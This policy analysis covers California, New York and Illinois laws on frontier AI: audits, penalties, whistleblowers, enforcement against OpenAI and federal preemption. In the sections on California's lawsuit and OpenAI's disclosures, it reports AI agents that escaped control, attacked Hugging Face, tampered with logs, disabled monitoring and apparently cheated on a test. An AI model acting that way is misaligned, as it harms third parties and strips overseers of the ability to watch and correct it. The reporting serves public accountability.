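Frontier AI auditors have no set ratio to calculate, as auditors in New York City do, and no standards like those for financial audits. The closest substitute is the developer's own framework. An Illinois auditor could have a firmer basis for a finding than EY had when it examined how YouTube assessed systemic risks, provided the framework contains numbers. If the framework is vague, the auditor will probably check the company's procedures, as EY seems to have done with YouTube.

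Failures in financial auditing also tend to become visible eventually. A company with false accounts may run out of money, and its investors then lose their savings, sue, and ask what the auditor did. After Enron collapsed, Congress could investigate a specific failure and repair the rules. Catastrophes are too rare to expose bad AI audits this way, so it is riskier to copy the pre-2002 system and wait for a scandal to reveal its faults.

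The small number of frontier developers is an advantage that none of the precedents had. The PCAOB can inspect only a fraction of the audits of listed companies, and New York City does not know how many employers its law covers. A state with a dozen audits a year could recheck every one, but it would need full access to the auditors' evidence, and the Illinois Act entitles the state only to a redacted report.

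## Can these laws be enforced, and do they change what developers do?

A state attorney general can seek penalties against a large developer that breaks these laws, but by early December 2026 no attorney general was publicly known to have done so. SB 53, the only one of the three laws in force, has led to one prominent allegation, made by a watchdog group in February, that OpenAI broke its own safety rules. In November California's attorney general sued OpenAI over cyberattacks by its AI agents, but the suit relied on general laws on unfair business practices and public nuisance.

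### How large are the penalties?

In California, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, depending on how serious it is. Members of the public cannot sue over a breach of these duties (National Law Review, *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks*, 2026). New York and Illinois also leave enforcement to the attorney general, but allow up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

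A large developer risks a penalty if it fails to publish a required document or report a critical safety incident, makes a prohibited false statement, or doesn't follow its own framework. Smaller frontier developers in California must also report incidents and avoid false statements, but SB 53 sets no penalty if they don't.

SB 53 does not define how to count violations. Suppose Northfield AI, the hypothetical developer from earlier sections, skips its pathogen test for one model and then publishes a report claiming that it ran the test. A court could find one breach of the framework and one false statement. Northfield would then owe at most $6 million across the three states, or $10 million if New York and Illinois treated the false statement as a later violation. If a California court instead counted each day the untested model stayed on sale as a separate violation, the state's maximum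 would pass $90 million after about three months.

Even the higher cap, $3 million for a single violation, is small compared with a large developer's revenue. It is 0.6% of $500 million, the revenue above which a developer counts as large. Anthropic said in May 2026 that its revenue was running at over $47 billion a year. At that rate, it would take in $3 million in about half an hour.

To deter a company, a penalty has to outweigh what the company gains by breaking the law. A developer with $47 billion in annual revenue takes in about $900 million a week. If finishing a safety test delayed a release by a week and cost the company 1% of that week's revenue, it would lose $9 million, three times the higher cap. A company that cared only about money would skip the test even if it expected to pay the penalty.

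New York could make its penalties easier to impose, because the new office in its Department of Financial Services can write rules under the RAISE Act. The office could, for example, require every framework to name the executive who approves a release, which would give the attorney general a clear rule to enforce. The department took this approach to cybersecurity in 2017, when it issued detailed rules for banks and insurers, and it has since fined companies that broke them.

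### When is a false statement illegal?

All three states prohibit frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage it. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their frameworks. The ban does not apply to statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances, so an honest but careless statement can still be illegal.

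Suppose Northfield's chief executive tells a journalist that the company's filters block 99% of dangerous requests, based on a test result that a software error had inflated. The exception would probably protect the company if she had read the result and had no reason to doubt it, but not if the engineers had warned her about the error. Claiming that Northfield "takes safety extremely seriously" would be safer for the company, because the state could hardly prove that false.

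### Which whistleblowers do the laws protect?

California and Illinois prohibit developers from retaliating against certain employees who report catastrophic risks or violations of the law. In California, an employee who suffers retaliation can sue the developer without waiting for the attorney general. Large developers must also give these employees a way to report concerns anonymously inside the company.

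California's whistleblower protection covers only employees whose work involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises late amendments that narrowed eligibility and weakened other safeguards.

An employee outside that group still has some protection. Suppose a Northfield salesperson learns that the company released a model without its filter test. California's general whistleblower law protects employees who reasonably believe that their employer broke a law, and SB 53 requires Northfield to follow its framework. She could therefore rely on the general law to report the missing test. But if she reported that the test was too easy, she might have no protection, because an easy test breaks no law. New York also has a general whistleblower law covering workers in every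 industry.

### What follows from a bad audit report?

None of the three states requires a clean audit before a developer can release a model. Suppose Northfield's first Illinois auditor reports in March 2029 that staff skipped the pathogen test for one model. Northfield must publish a summary of the findings, but it can keep selling the model and release new ones.

The report could still help the attorney general, because breaking the framework is itself a violation, even if the auditor found that Northfield "substantially complied". However, a judge would probably want the test records or the auditor's testimony as well as the auditor's conclusion, and Northfield may have stopped the auditor from copying the records. The Act also does not require the attorney general to respond to a bad report.

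Financial audits have stronger consequences. If an auditor refuses to give an opinion on a US public company's accounts, the company generally cannot meet its filing duties and may eventually be delisted from its stock exchange. Illinois could similarly have prohibited a developer from making new releases until it corrected a serious breach. That would have made audits much harder to ignore, but it would also have given developers a much stronger reason to look for a lenient auditor.

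### The GPT-5.3-Codex allegation

On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software and the first it had rated "High" for cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the framework required special safeguards for such models, to stop them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards and so had broken SB 53.

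OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. In its view, a model needed the extra safeguards only if it combined high cybersecurity risk with "long-range autonomy", the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" but said it had clarified its meaning in the safety report released with the model. Its tests had found no long-range autonomy, and its internal experts agreed. OpenAI also admitted that it had no definitive way to measure this ability and relied on indirect tests.

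The Midas Project countered that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. It also argued that OpenAI should have clarified any ambiguity before the release. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode did not find the wording ambiguous. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026) describes the model as able to take on "long-running tasks", although OpenAI may have had much longer tasks in mind when it wrote about long-range autonomy.

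A court would first have to decide whether the Preparedness Framework was OpenAI's legally binding framework. OpenAI did not publish its separate Frontier Governance Framework until May. Nolan reports that in a February reply, OpenAI disputed what its commitments meant but did not dispute whether SB 53 made them binding.

The court would then have to choose between the two readings, and SB 53 does not specify how to interpret an unclear promise. Courts often read an ambiguous insurance policy against the insurer that drafted it. Vague wording would be risky for developers if courts treated frameworks the same way, but would protect them if courts accepted any reasonable interpretation by the developer.

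The good-faith exception covers false statements, so it might protect OpenAI's claim that it complied, but it does not excuse a breach of the framework. An honest misreading could still reduce the penalty, which depends on how serious the violation was.

The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could not confirm or deny any investigation. No public action over this release has followed. Outsiders could make the allegation because OpenAI had published a commitment specific enough to compare with its conduct. They could not check the tests and expert judgements behind OpenAI's defence, though an auditor could have.

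### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation into OpenAI in September, after hundreds of its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* reports that Bonta then served a subpoena for more information. He sued OpenAI on 16 November. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* describes the suit as the first by a state over these attacks.

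The title page of California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, not SB 53. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about how safely it tested its models, broke its own internal policies and ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. He also says OpenAI admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) notes that OpenAI reported these cases itself and that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

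OpenAI replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

#### Why use older laws?

SB 53 would probably have been a weaker basis for this case. It penalises a developer for breaking its framework, but not for breaking an internal policy outside the framework. Under the Unfair Competition Law, the state can argue that OpenAI's public assurances were misleading. The state generally has to show only that the public was likely to be misled, not that OpenAI meant to deceive anyone.

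It is also unclear whether SB 53 required OpenAI to report the attack. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes reportable incidents as only those involving deaths, injuries or a catastrophic risk that materialises. It omits the law's fourth category, in which a model deceives its developer to subvert its controls in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

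The state could argue that the agents did this when they escaped and tampered with logs. OpenAI could reply that the agents were trying to cheat on a test and that this did not make a catastrophe materially more likely. Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026) reports that Governor Newsom's September order asked for recommendations to add loss-of-control incidents like this one to the definition. That suggests he doubted whether the current wording covered them.

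The older laws also offer broader remedies than SB 53, whose penalty section provides only for fines. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from them, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). A breach of SB 53 might also violate the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful practices.

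Bonta is seeking penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted 80 violations by each of the two named defendants, the total would be $400,000. But courts can count each deceptive statement as a separate violation. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for deceptive marketing of surgical mesh, at $1,250 per violation. Counted that way, penalties under the older law could far exceed those under SB 53.

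#### Getting the evidence

California Attorney General Bonta alleges that OpenAI obstructed his investigation. He says it answered his subpoenas with some publicly available information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. Myrow (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* that OpenAI denies stonewalling and says it briefed his office several times.

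Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that the lawsuit could produce a fuller account of the attack, because each side can demand documents from the other. Much of that evidence may never become public if the parties settle before trial. If Bonta's account is right, a state that cannot get records with a subpoena would find it even harder to check whether a company follows its framework.

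Other states are also investigating. Fifteen have jointly demanded more transparency from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Private groups cannot enforce SB 53, but they can try other laws. A few days before Bonta sued, the campaign group Public Citizen and other nonprofits asked a court to pause AI development at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceX, according to Sostav's Russian report *Власти Калифорнии подали иск против OpenAI из-за рисков для общественной безопасности*.

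### SB 53's first year

| | Publicly known by early December 2026 | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints | The Midas Project's allegation | How many employees have reported concerns to the state |
| Investigations | An investigation of OpenAI over cyberattacks, which led to a suit under other laws | Whether the state investigated the GPT-5.3-Codex release |
| Incident reports | No published total | How many developers have filed, and about what |
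| Penalties | None | Whether the state has warned or negotiated with any developer in private |

More information should appear soon, because SB 53 requires California's Office of Emergency Services to publish an anonymised summary of critical safety incidents every year from 1 January 2027. The attorney general must publish a similar summary of reports from employees.

The lack of penalties shows neither that developers have complied nor that SB 53 is unenforceable. An enforcer can miss violations even in published documents, as New York City did with hiring software. SB 53 has also been in force for less than a year, and the attorney general may have undisclosed investigations open.

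### Are the duties too weak?

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* that the law gives officials no systematic way to discover broken promises. They have to rely on press reports, whistleblower tips and their own suspicions, so ARI expects them to act only in fairly egregious cases. The first year fits this prediction. Bonta sued after an attack that drew worldwide attention, while the less dramatic dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex led to no public action.

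ARI also points out that a developer could lawfully publish a framework saying that it does almost nothing about catastrophic risk because it considers the risk unimportant. A developer that found such a risk in a model already on the market would have no duty under SB 53 to reduce it. This accurately describes the statute's minimum, but a developer whose framework promises to reduce such risks must keep that promise. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Nolan that a violation would be "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets is".

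In *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, Winshell (2025) attributes some of these weaknesses to technology industry lobbying. Newsom's November recommendations would address several of them. They would let the state order the immediate shutdown of a model in an emergency, according to Random Lengths News, and limit recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

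Another worry is that state officials lack the staff and expertise to confront companies this large. Eight state lawyers besides Bonta signed the complaint against OpenAI, and they filed it only four months after the attack. Bonta's office is also building expertise through an AI oversight programme, according to Mediafax's *California înființează un departament de supraveghere a inteligenței artificiale*. Michael Chen, who worked on the *Trust but Verify* study by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports. The added expertise is useful, but one lawsuit against one company does not show that a state could monitor a dozen developers continuously.

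### Could the laws work without large fines?

Supporters argue that the laws matter because they turn voluntary promises into legal duties. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said SB 53 provides "real accountability" (Jacobs, 2025, *California becomes first state to require AI companies to disclose safety protocols*). The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute gives their argument some support. Before 2026, the Midas Project could only have accused OpenAI of breaking a voluntary promise, but once SB 53 was in force, OpenAI had to defend its compliance with a law, even though it faced no known penalty.

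But a company can respond to binding promises by making weaker ones. OpenAI wrote its loosely worded May framework after this dispute. That does not prove the law made the company more cautious about what it promised, because its earlier frameworks were also vague in places.

Published statements can also become evidence. The Associated Press reports that Bonta uses OpenAI's disclosures against it, including its report in October that agents used inside the company had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring. The same material could help someone suing over an injury, and such lawsuits could cost a developer more than a fine. Reuters reports that OpenAI already faces more than 30 lawsuits over a mass shooting in Canada. However, a company whose disclosures are quoted in a complaint may publish less next time.

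The lack of fines matters less if the main purpose of SB 53 is to inform later laws, as Singer, Ziosi and colleagues argue. Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, also presented it as a transparency measure in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. But the Hugging Face attack, which did the most to prompt California's new proposals, became public through the companies involved, not through any known SB 53 report. Outsiders cannot tell whether the law's confidential reports also informed officials.

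There is less evidence that investors, insurers or employees enforce the laws indirectly. An insurer could charge a developer more after a bad audit, and an investor could demand changes, but the first Illinois audits are more than a year away. Employees have spoken out, including a researcher who resigned from Anthropic with a warning that AI could kill everyone, but their warnings are more about the technology itself than about breaches of a published framework.

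### Are the duties too heavy?

Some critics think SB 53 is already too demanding. Jacobs reports that the Chamber of Progress, a lobbying group, warned that it could discourage startups and lead young companies to build elsewhere. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz saw some thoughtful provisions for startups but feared that the law could slow innovation and give the largest companies even more power.

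The law largely avoids the first problem, because most startups never train a frontier model, and any that do train one have lighter duties until they count as large. Investment has not visibly stopped. California attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, according to a report cited in the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Half of that money was linked to OpenAI and Anthropic. That share is consistent with the worry about concentration, but investors had strong reasons to favour those two companies even without SB 53.

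The cost of complying is also modest for large developers, which could afford even the outside audit that California does not require. Uncertainty could be a more serious burden, because if attorneys general can sue under broad laws on unfair practices, a developer that follows every rule in SB 53 still cannot be sure it has done enough.

### Have developers changed what they do?

SB 53 has changed some documents, including OpenAI's May framework. But many developers had published frameworks voluntarily before the law required them, so the existence of these frameworks does not by itself show that the law made their models safer.

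Developers have made some larger changes for other reasons. OpenAI strengthened its safeguards after the Hugging Face attack. On 16 September it published a new policy for disclosing incidents in which its models misbehave, and promised to lean towards transparency "even when significance is uncertain", according to Reuters. That promise goes beyond SB 53, but it came amid investigations and intense public pressure.

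Reuters also reports that OpenAI and other developers often disclosed breakouts by their agents weeks or months late, and sometimes only after independent researchers had discovered them. This does not prove that they broke SB 53, because the law requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state but not to the public. They have 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

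California's first incident summary in 2027 will be a better test. OpenAI alone has told the attorney general about more than 80 losses of control. If the summary includes only a handful of incidents from all developers, either companies are failing to report or, more likely, the legal definition excludes most of the events that now worry officials.

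## Could federal law displace or replace the state mandates?

Congress could override the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois, but it had not done so by early December 2026. The Trump administration has opposed state AI laws for a year with an executive order, a lawsuit and several proposals, none of which cancels a state law by itself. The leading House bill would replace the state duties with federal ones, including a yearly audit much like Illinois's. One of the bill's two main sponsors is now rewriting it so that stricter state laws survive.

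### Why an executive order cannot repeal a state law

Under the Constitution, a valid federal law overrides a state law that conflicts with it, a principle called preemption. Congress can preempt state law expressly by barring states from regulating a subject. Courts can also find preemption by implication, for example where a company cannot obey both laws or where federal rules leave no room for state ones. But Congress has not yet passed a statute on catastrophic risk from frontier AI that could conflict with the state laws.

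An executive order directs only federal officials. It can instruct them to sue a state, or to withhold money where Congress has let them, but it cannot repeal a state law. A federal agency can preempt state law only by using power that Congress gave it.

| Date | Federal move | Legal effect on state laws |
|---|---|---|
| 11 December 2025 | Executive Order 14365 creates a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws, and bars states with "onerous" ones from some federal broadband money | None, unless a court agrees or a state gives way |
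| 12 February 2026 | A White House office writes to a Utah senator that a frontier AI bill there is "unfixable" | None, but the bill died |
| 20 March 2026 | The White House asks Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" | None |
| 1 July 2026 | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) seeks comment on a policy statement that federal law already preempts some state AI rules | None while it remains a proposal |

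The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, has argued at each step that neither the president nor the FTC can preempt state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). No court had ruled on the FTC's theory by late November.

But federal pressure can work without a court ruling. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's 2024 AI Act, which regulated the use of AI in decisions such as hiring. Colorado replaced the law in May with a milder one before any judge decided the cases. The Utah bill would have made large developers publish safety plans and report incidents. It had cleared a House committee without dissent before the White House letter (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). Broadband Breakfast's account of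 the year's federal moves lists no lawsuit against the three frontier laws.

### The Great American AI Act

On 4 June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). Its frontier provisions borrow heavily from state laws and would require developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish and follow a framework covering nearly the same ten topics.

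They would also have to retain an independent verification organization (IVO) twice a year. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation would license IVOs and could revoke their licences. The IVO would check compliance, as the Illinois auditor does, and also assess whether the developer's safeguards were adequate, which no state requires.

Under the draft, safeguards are adequate if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose an IVO believes that a model from Northfield AI, the fictional developer from earlier sections, has a one in 10,000 chance each year of contributing to a disaster costing $1 trillion. The expected loss is $100 million a year, so the model passes if it brings its users $2 billion in benefits. If the chance is one in 100, the expected loss is $10 billion and the model fails. Competent assessors could easily disagree by a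 factor of 100 about the probability of an event that has never happened, so licensed IVOs might reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

The IVO would have broader access than an Illinois auditor because the draft expressly covers staff and systems as well as records. It would have to describe any material limit on its access and warn the government within seven days of deciding that an earlier finding no longer held.

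But the public would see less. The reports would go to the federal government and to any state attorney general who asked for them, and the draft exempts them from freedom of information requests. It does not require developers to publish them.

Penalties would reach $1 million per violation, and each day would count as a separate violation, a point SB 53 leaves open. The draft does not penalise a developer merely for rejecting the IVO's recommendations, but the developer must report what action, "if any", it has taken on them. A licensed IVO would be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless a victim proved willful misconduct. That would reassure careful IVOs worried about ruinous claims, but the main deterrent against careless work would then be the threat of losing their licence.

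#### What the draft would do to state law

Under the draft, states could not "establish, continue in effect, or enforce" any law specifically regulating the development of an AI model. The draft's definition of development includes deciding, before release, whether a model meets safety thresholds, which is the core of a state framework. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* claims that the draft would not override the state frontier laws, but that claim is hard to reconcile with the draft's text.

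States could still regulate what happens after a developer deploys a model, so they might keep some requirements, such as incident reports about released models. They could also enforce generally applicable laws, such as those behind California's suit against OpenAI.

The federal duties and the ban on state laws would both expire three years after enactment unless Congress renewed them, but the ban would start first. If the draft became law on 1 March 2027, the ban would take effect immediately, so Illinois could not require its first audits in January 2028. Developers would have until 1 March 2028 to publish a federal framework and retain an IVO. For up to a year, developers might not need a framework under state or federal law, and the federal duties could end in March 2030 after only two years.

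### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan later split the draft into smaller bills. They introduced the frontier provisions on 23 July as the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which had three sponsors from each party, as LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows.

The new bill assigns the two kinds of review by company size. A large developer, with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, would need a yearly compliance audit. A very large one, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending, would also need a licensed IVO to keep assessing whether its safeguards were adequate. The spending test covers companies that have built a powerful model but have few customers, which the state laws can miss.

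The audit clause in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) clearly draws on Illinois's law. It repeats the state's rules on the auditor's competence and financial interests, and the 90-day allowance for newly large companies. However, its audit is narrower than Illinois's because it covers only compliance with the developer's framework.

The bill would also require federal officials to set minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days, which none of the three states has done. The bill would let officials raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending but not lower them, so officials could only narrow the law's reach.

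The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office explains that developers would publish a redacted audit report, which reverses the secrecy of the June draft. The commerce secretary could also suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Fathom (2026), the group that brought the IVO idea to California, praised the bill but wanted the government to be able to make companies fix weaknesses before a catastrophe was imminent.

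As introduced, the bill bars states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting for catastrophic risk. A state could argue that the word "new" exempts existing laws. But Trahan's office names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the kind of law the clause targets.

#### After the election

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November. On 19 November, Trahan released a revised outline that would preempt only state laws weaker than the federal one. She had not published the full text by 29 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that she may proceed without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes. Her version would also add audits of recursive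 self-improvement.

The current bill will lapse when the new Congress begins in January, so its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats, four short of the number usually needed to end debate, and they lack the two-thirds majorities needed to override a veto. A federal law in 2027 would therefore need Republican votes and probably Trump's signature.

### A floor or a ceiling?

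Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call (2026) that the June draft would turn the existing state floor into "a federal ceiling". States may set a minimum wage higher than the federal one, but under the draft Illinois could not tighten its audits while the ban lasted, even if it found that they missed serious breaches.

Trahan's revision answers this objection, but safety laws are harder to compare than wages because one law can be stricter in some respects and weaker in others. Illinois requires reports of critical safety incidents within 72 hours, while the June draft allowed 15 days for most of them. But the draft counted any theft of a model's weights as an incident, and Illinois counts it only if someone dies or is hurt. A court that compared the laws as a whole would have to decide which difference mattered more. Comparing them duty by duty would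 be easier, but developers would then have to follow whichever law was stricter on each duty.

### Deemed compliance in Illinois

Illinois's deemed-compliance clause lets the state emergency management agency designate a federal standard as equivalent to a state duty. A developer that meets the federal standard then counts as meeting the state duty. California has a similar clause for reports of critical safety incidents.

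Unlike preemption, which Congress can impose against a state's wishes, deemed compliance depends on a state agency judging the federal standard good enough. Illinois would keep its law and could rely on it again if the federal standard weakened.

A designated standard can replace only the duty it matches, so a federal reporting rule could replace Illinois's incident reports and leave the audit requirement in place. Even if the clause applies to the audit, the FRONTIER Act's audit covers fewer duties, so the agency would have to decide whether it was still equivalent.

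### The White House Accord and embedded evaluators

Developers have also offered to accept outside review without a law requiring it. On 29 September 2026 Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that nobody can enforce in court. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and that Trump promised to name someone to oversee it.

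Earlier that month Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that outside evaluators work inside AI companies. He committed Anthropic to this regardless of what others did, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. California is considering requiring on-site reviewers by law.

| Arrangement | Who picks the reviewer? | What must the company publish? | What follows from a breach? |
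|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois audit, from 2028 | The developer | A summary and a redacted report | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Great American AI Act, June draft | The developer, from licensed IVOs | The framework, but not the audit report | Up to $1 million per violation per day; court orders |
| White House Accord | Apparently the company | Nothing that a court could enforce | No legal penalty |
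| Embedded evaluators | Apparently the company | Whatever it agrees with the evaluator | No legal penalty under the pledge itself |

An embedded evaluator would probably see more than an Illinois auditor, but the company that invited the evaluator could also end its access.

State law can make these voluntary pledges partly enforceable. If Anthropic wrote its pledge into its published framework, California could penalise it for refusing to admit an evaluator. A company would also risk violating the states' bans on misleading statements if it claimed to host independent evaluators after turning them away. A federal law that displaced the state duties without replacing them would therefore also weaken the voluntary pledges.

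### Constitutional objections

Even without a federal statute, a developer could challenge the state laws under the Constitution. No court is publicly known to have ruled on such a challenge to a frontier AI law.

#### Compelled speech

The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to restrict it. Courts generally let states require businesses to disclose uncontroversial facts about their products. They are more suspicious when a state makes a company express an opinion on a disputed subject, and a developer could argue that a state does this when it requires a framework explaining how the developer's models might cause a catastrophe.

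Recent rulings give the argument some support. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the federal appeals court that covers California found that the state probably could not make social media companies report how they defined and policed hate speech, extremism and disinformation. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), it objected to a law that made companies assess whether their services might expose children to harmful material. In November 2025 it temporarily blocked a California law that would require companies with more than $500 million in revenue to publish their climate-related financial risks.

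The climate law is closest in form to SB 53 because it also requires large companies to publish an account of risk. The two 2024 cases concerned users' lawful speech, which the court feared the state was pressing companies to suppress. California could reply that SB 53 concerns a company's own product and harms such as mass casualties, and that the company chooses what its framework promises. In March 2026, a federal trial judge refused to suspend another California disclosure law while xAI's challenge to it continued. That law requires summaries of AI training data.

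Illinois would have to defend a more unusual requirement, that a developer publish an auditor's criticism of it. The state could argue that whether staff ran a required test is a factual question, and that investors have long received auditors' opinions on company accounts. That defence is weaker for a broad judgement such as "substantially complied" than for specific findings. The California rulings would not bind federal courts in Illinois or New York.

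#### Burden on interstate commerce

The Constitution gives Congress power over trade between states, and courts infer that states may not discriminate against out-of-state businesses or burden interstate trade excessively. A developer could argue that because it trains one model for the whole country, Illinois in effect regulates work done in California.

The Supreme Court made this argument harder to win in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). It upheld a California ban on selling pork from pigs kept in very small pens, although nearly all the affected farms were in other states. The Court refused to invalidate a law merely because it changed how companies operated elsewhere. The three frontier laws apply the same thresholds to local and out-of-state developers, and they are so similar that one framework can largely satisfy them all. The argument would be stronger if twenty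 states each demanded a separate audit by a different method.

### One national rule or state experiment?

The case for one federal rule is that the same models reach every state. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, warned that inconsistent laws would burden small businesses most (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). CCIA estimates that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion would be extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, and the figure rests on CCIA's own assumptions.

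Neither point applies much to the frontier laws, which place their heavier duties only on the largest developers. Most of the 131 state AI laws that CCIA counted in 2025 concern other matters. A better argument for federal control is that the federal government can use classified information about weapons and could inspect every developer under one system. A developer audited by a federally licensed reviewer would also not have to repeat the same audit for several states.

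Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote Utah's failed bill, defends states as "laboratories of democracy" but accepts that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines. He objects to freezing state law, and said of the time limit that first appeared in the June draft that "three years is a lifetime in AI." Alan Butler of EPIC wants Congress to find the strongest state protections and match them, which would leave states little reason to go further.

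The Illinois audit requirement shows how state experiments can help Congress. Illinois enacted it in July, and a close copy appeared in a federal bill the same month. But nobody has yet carried out the audit it requires. If federal law displaced the Illinois mandate before 2028, legislators would lose their first chance to see whether such an audit finds anything.
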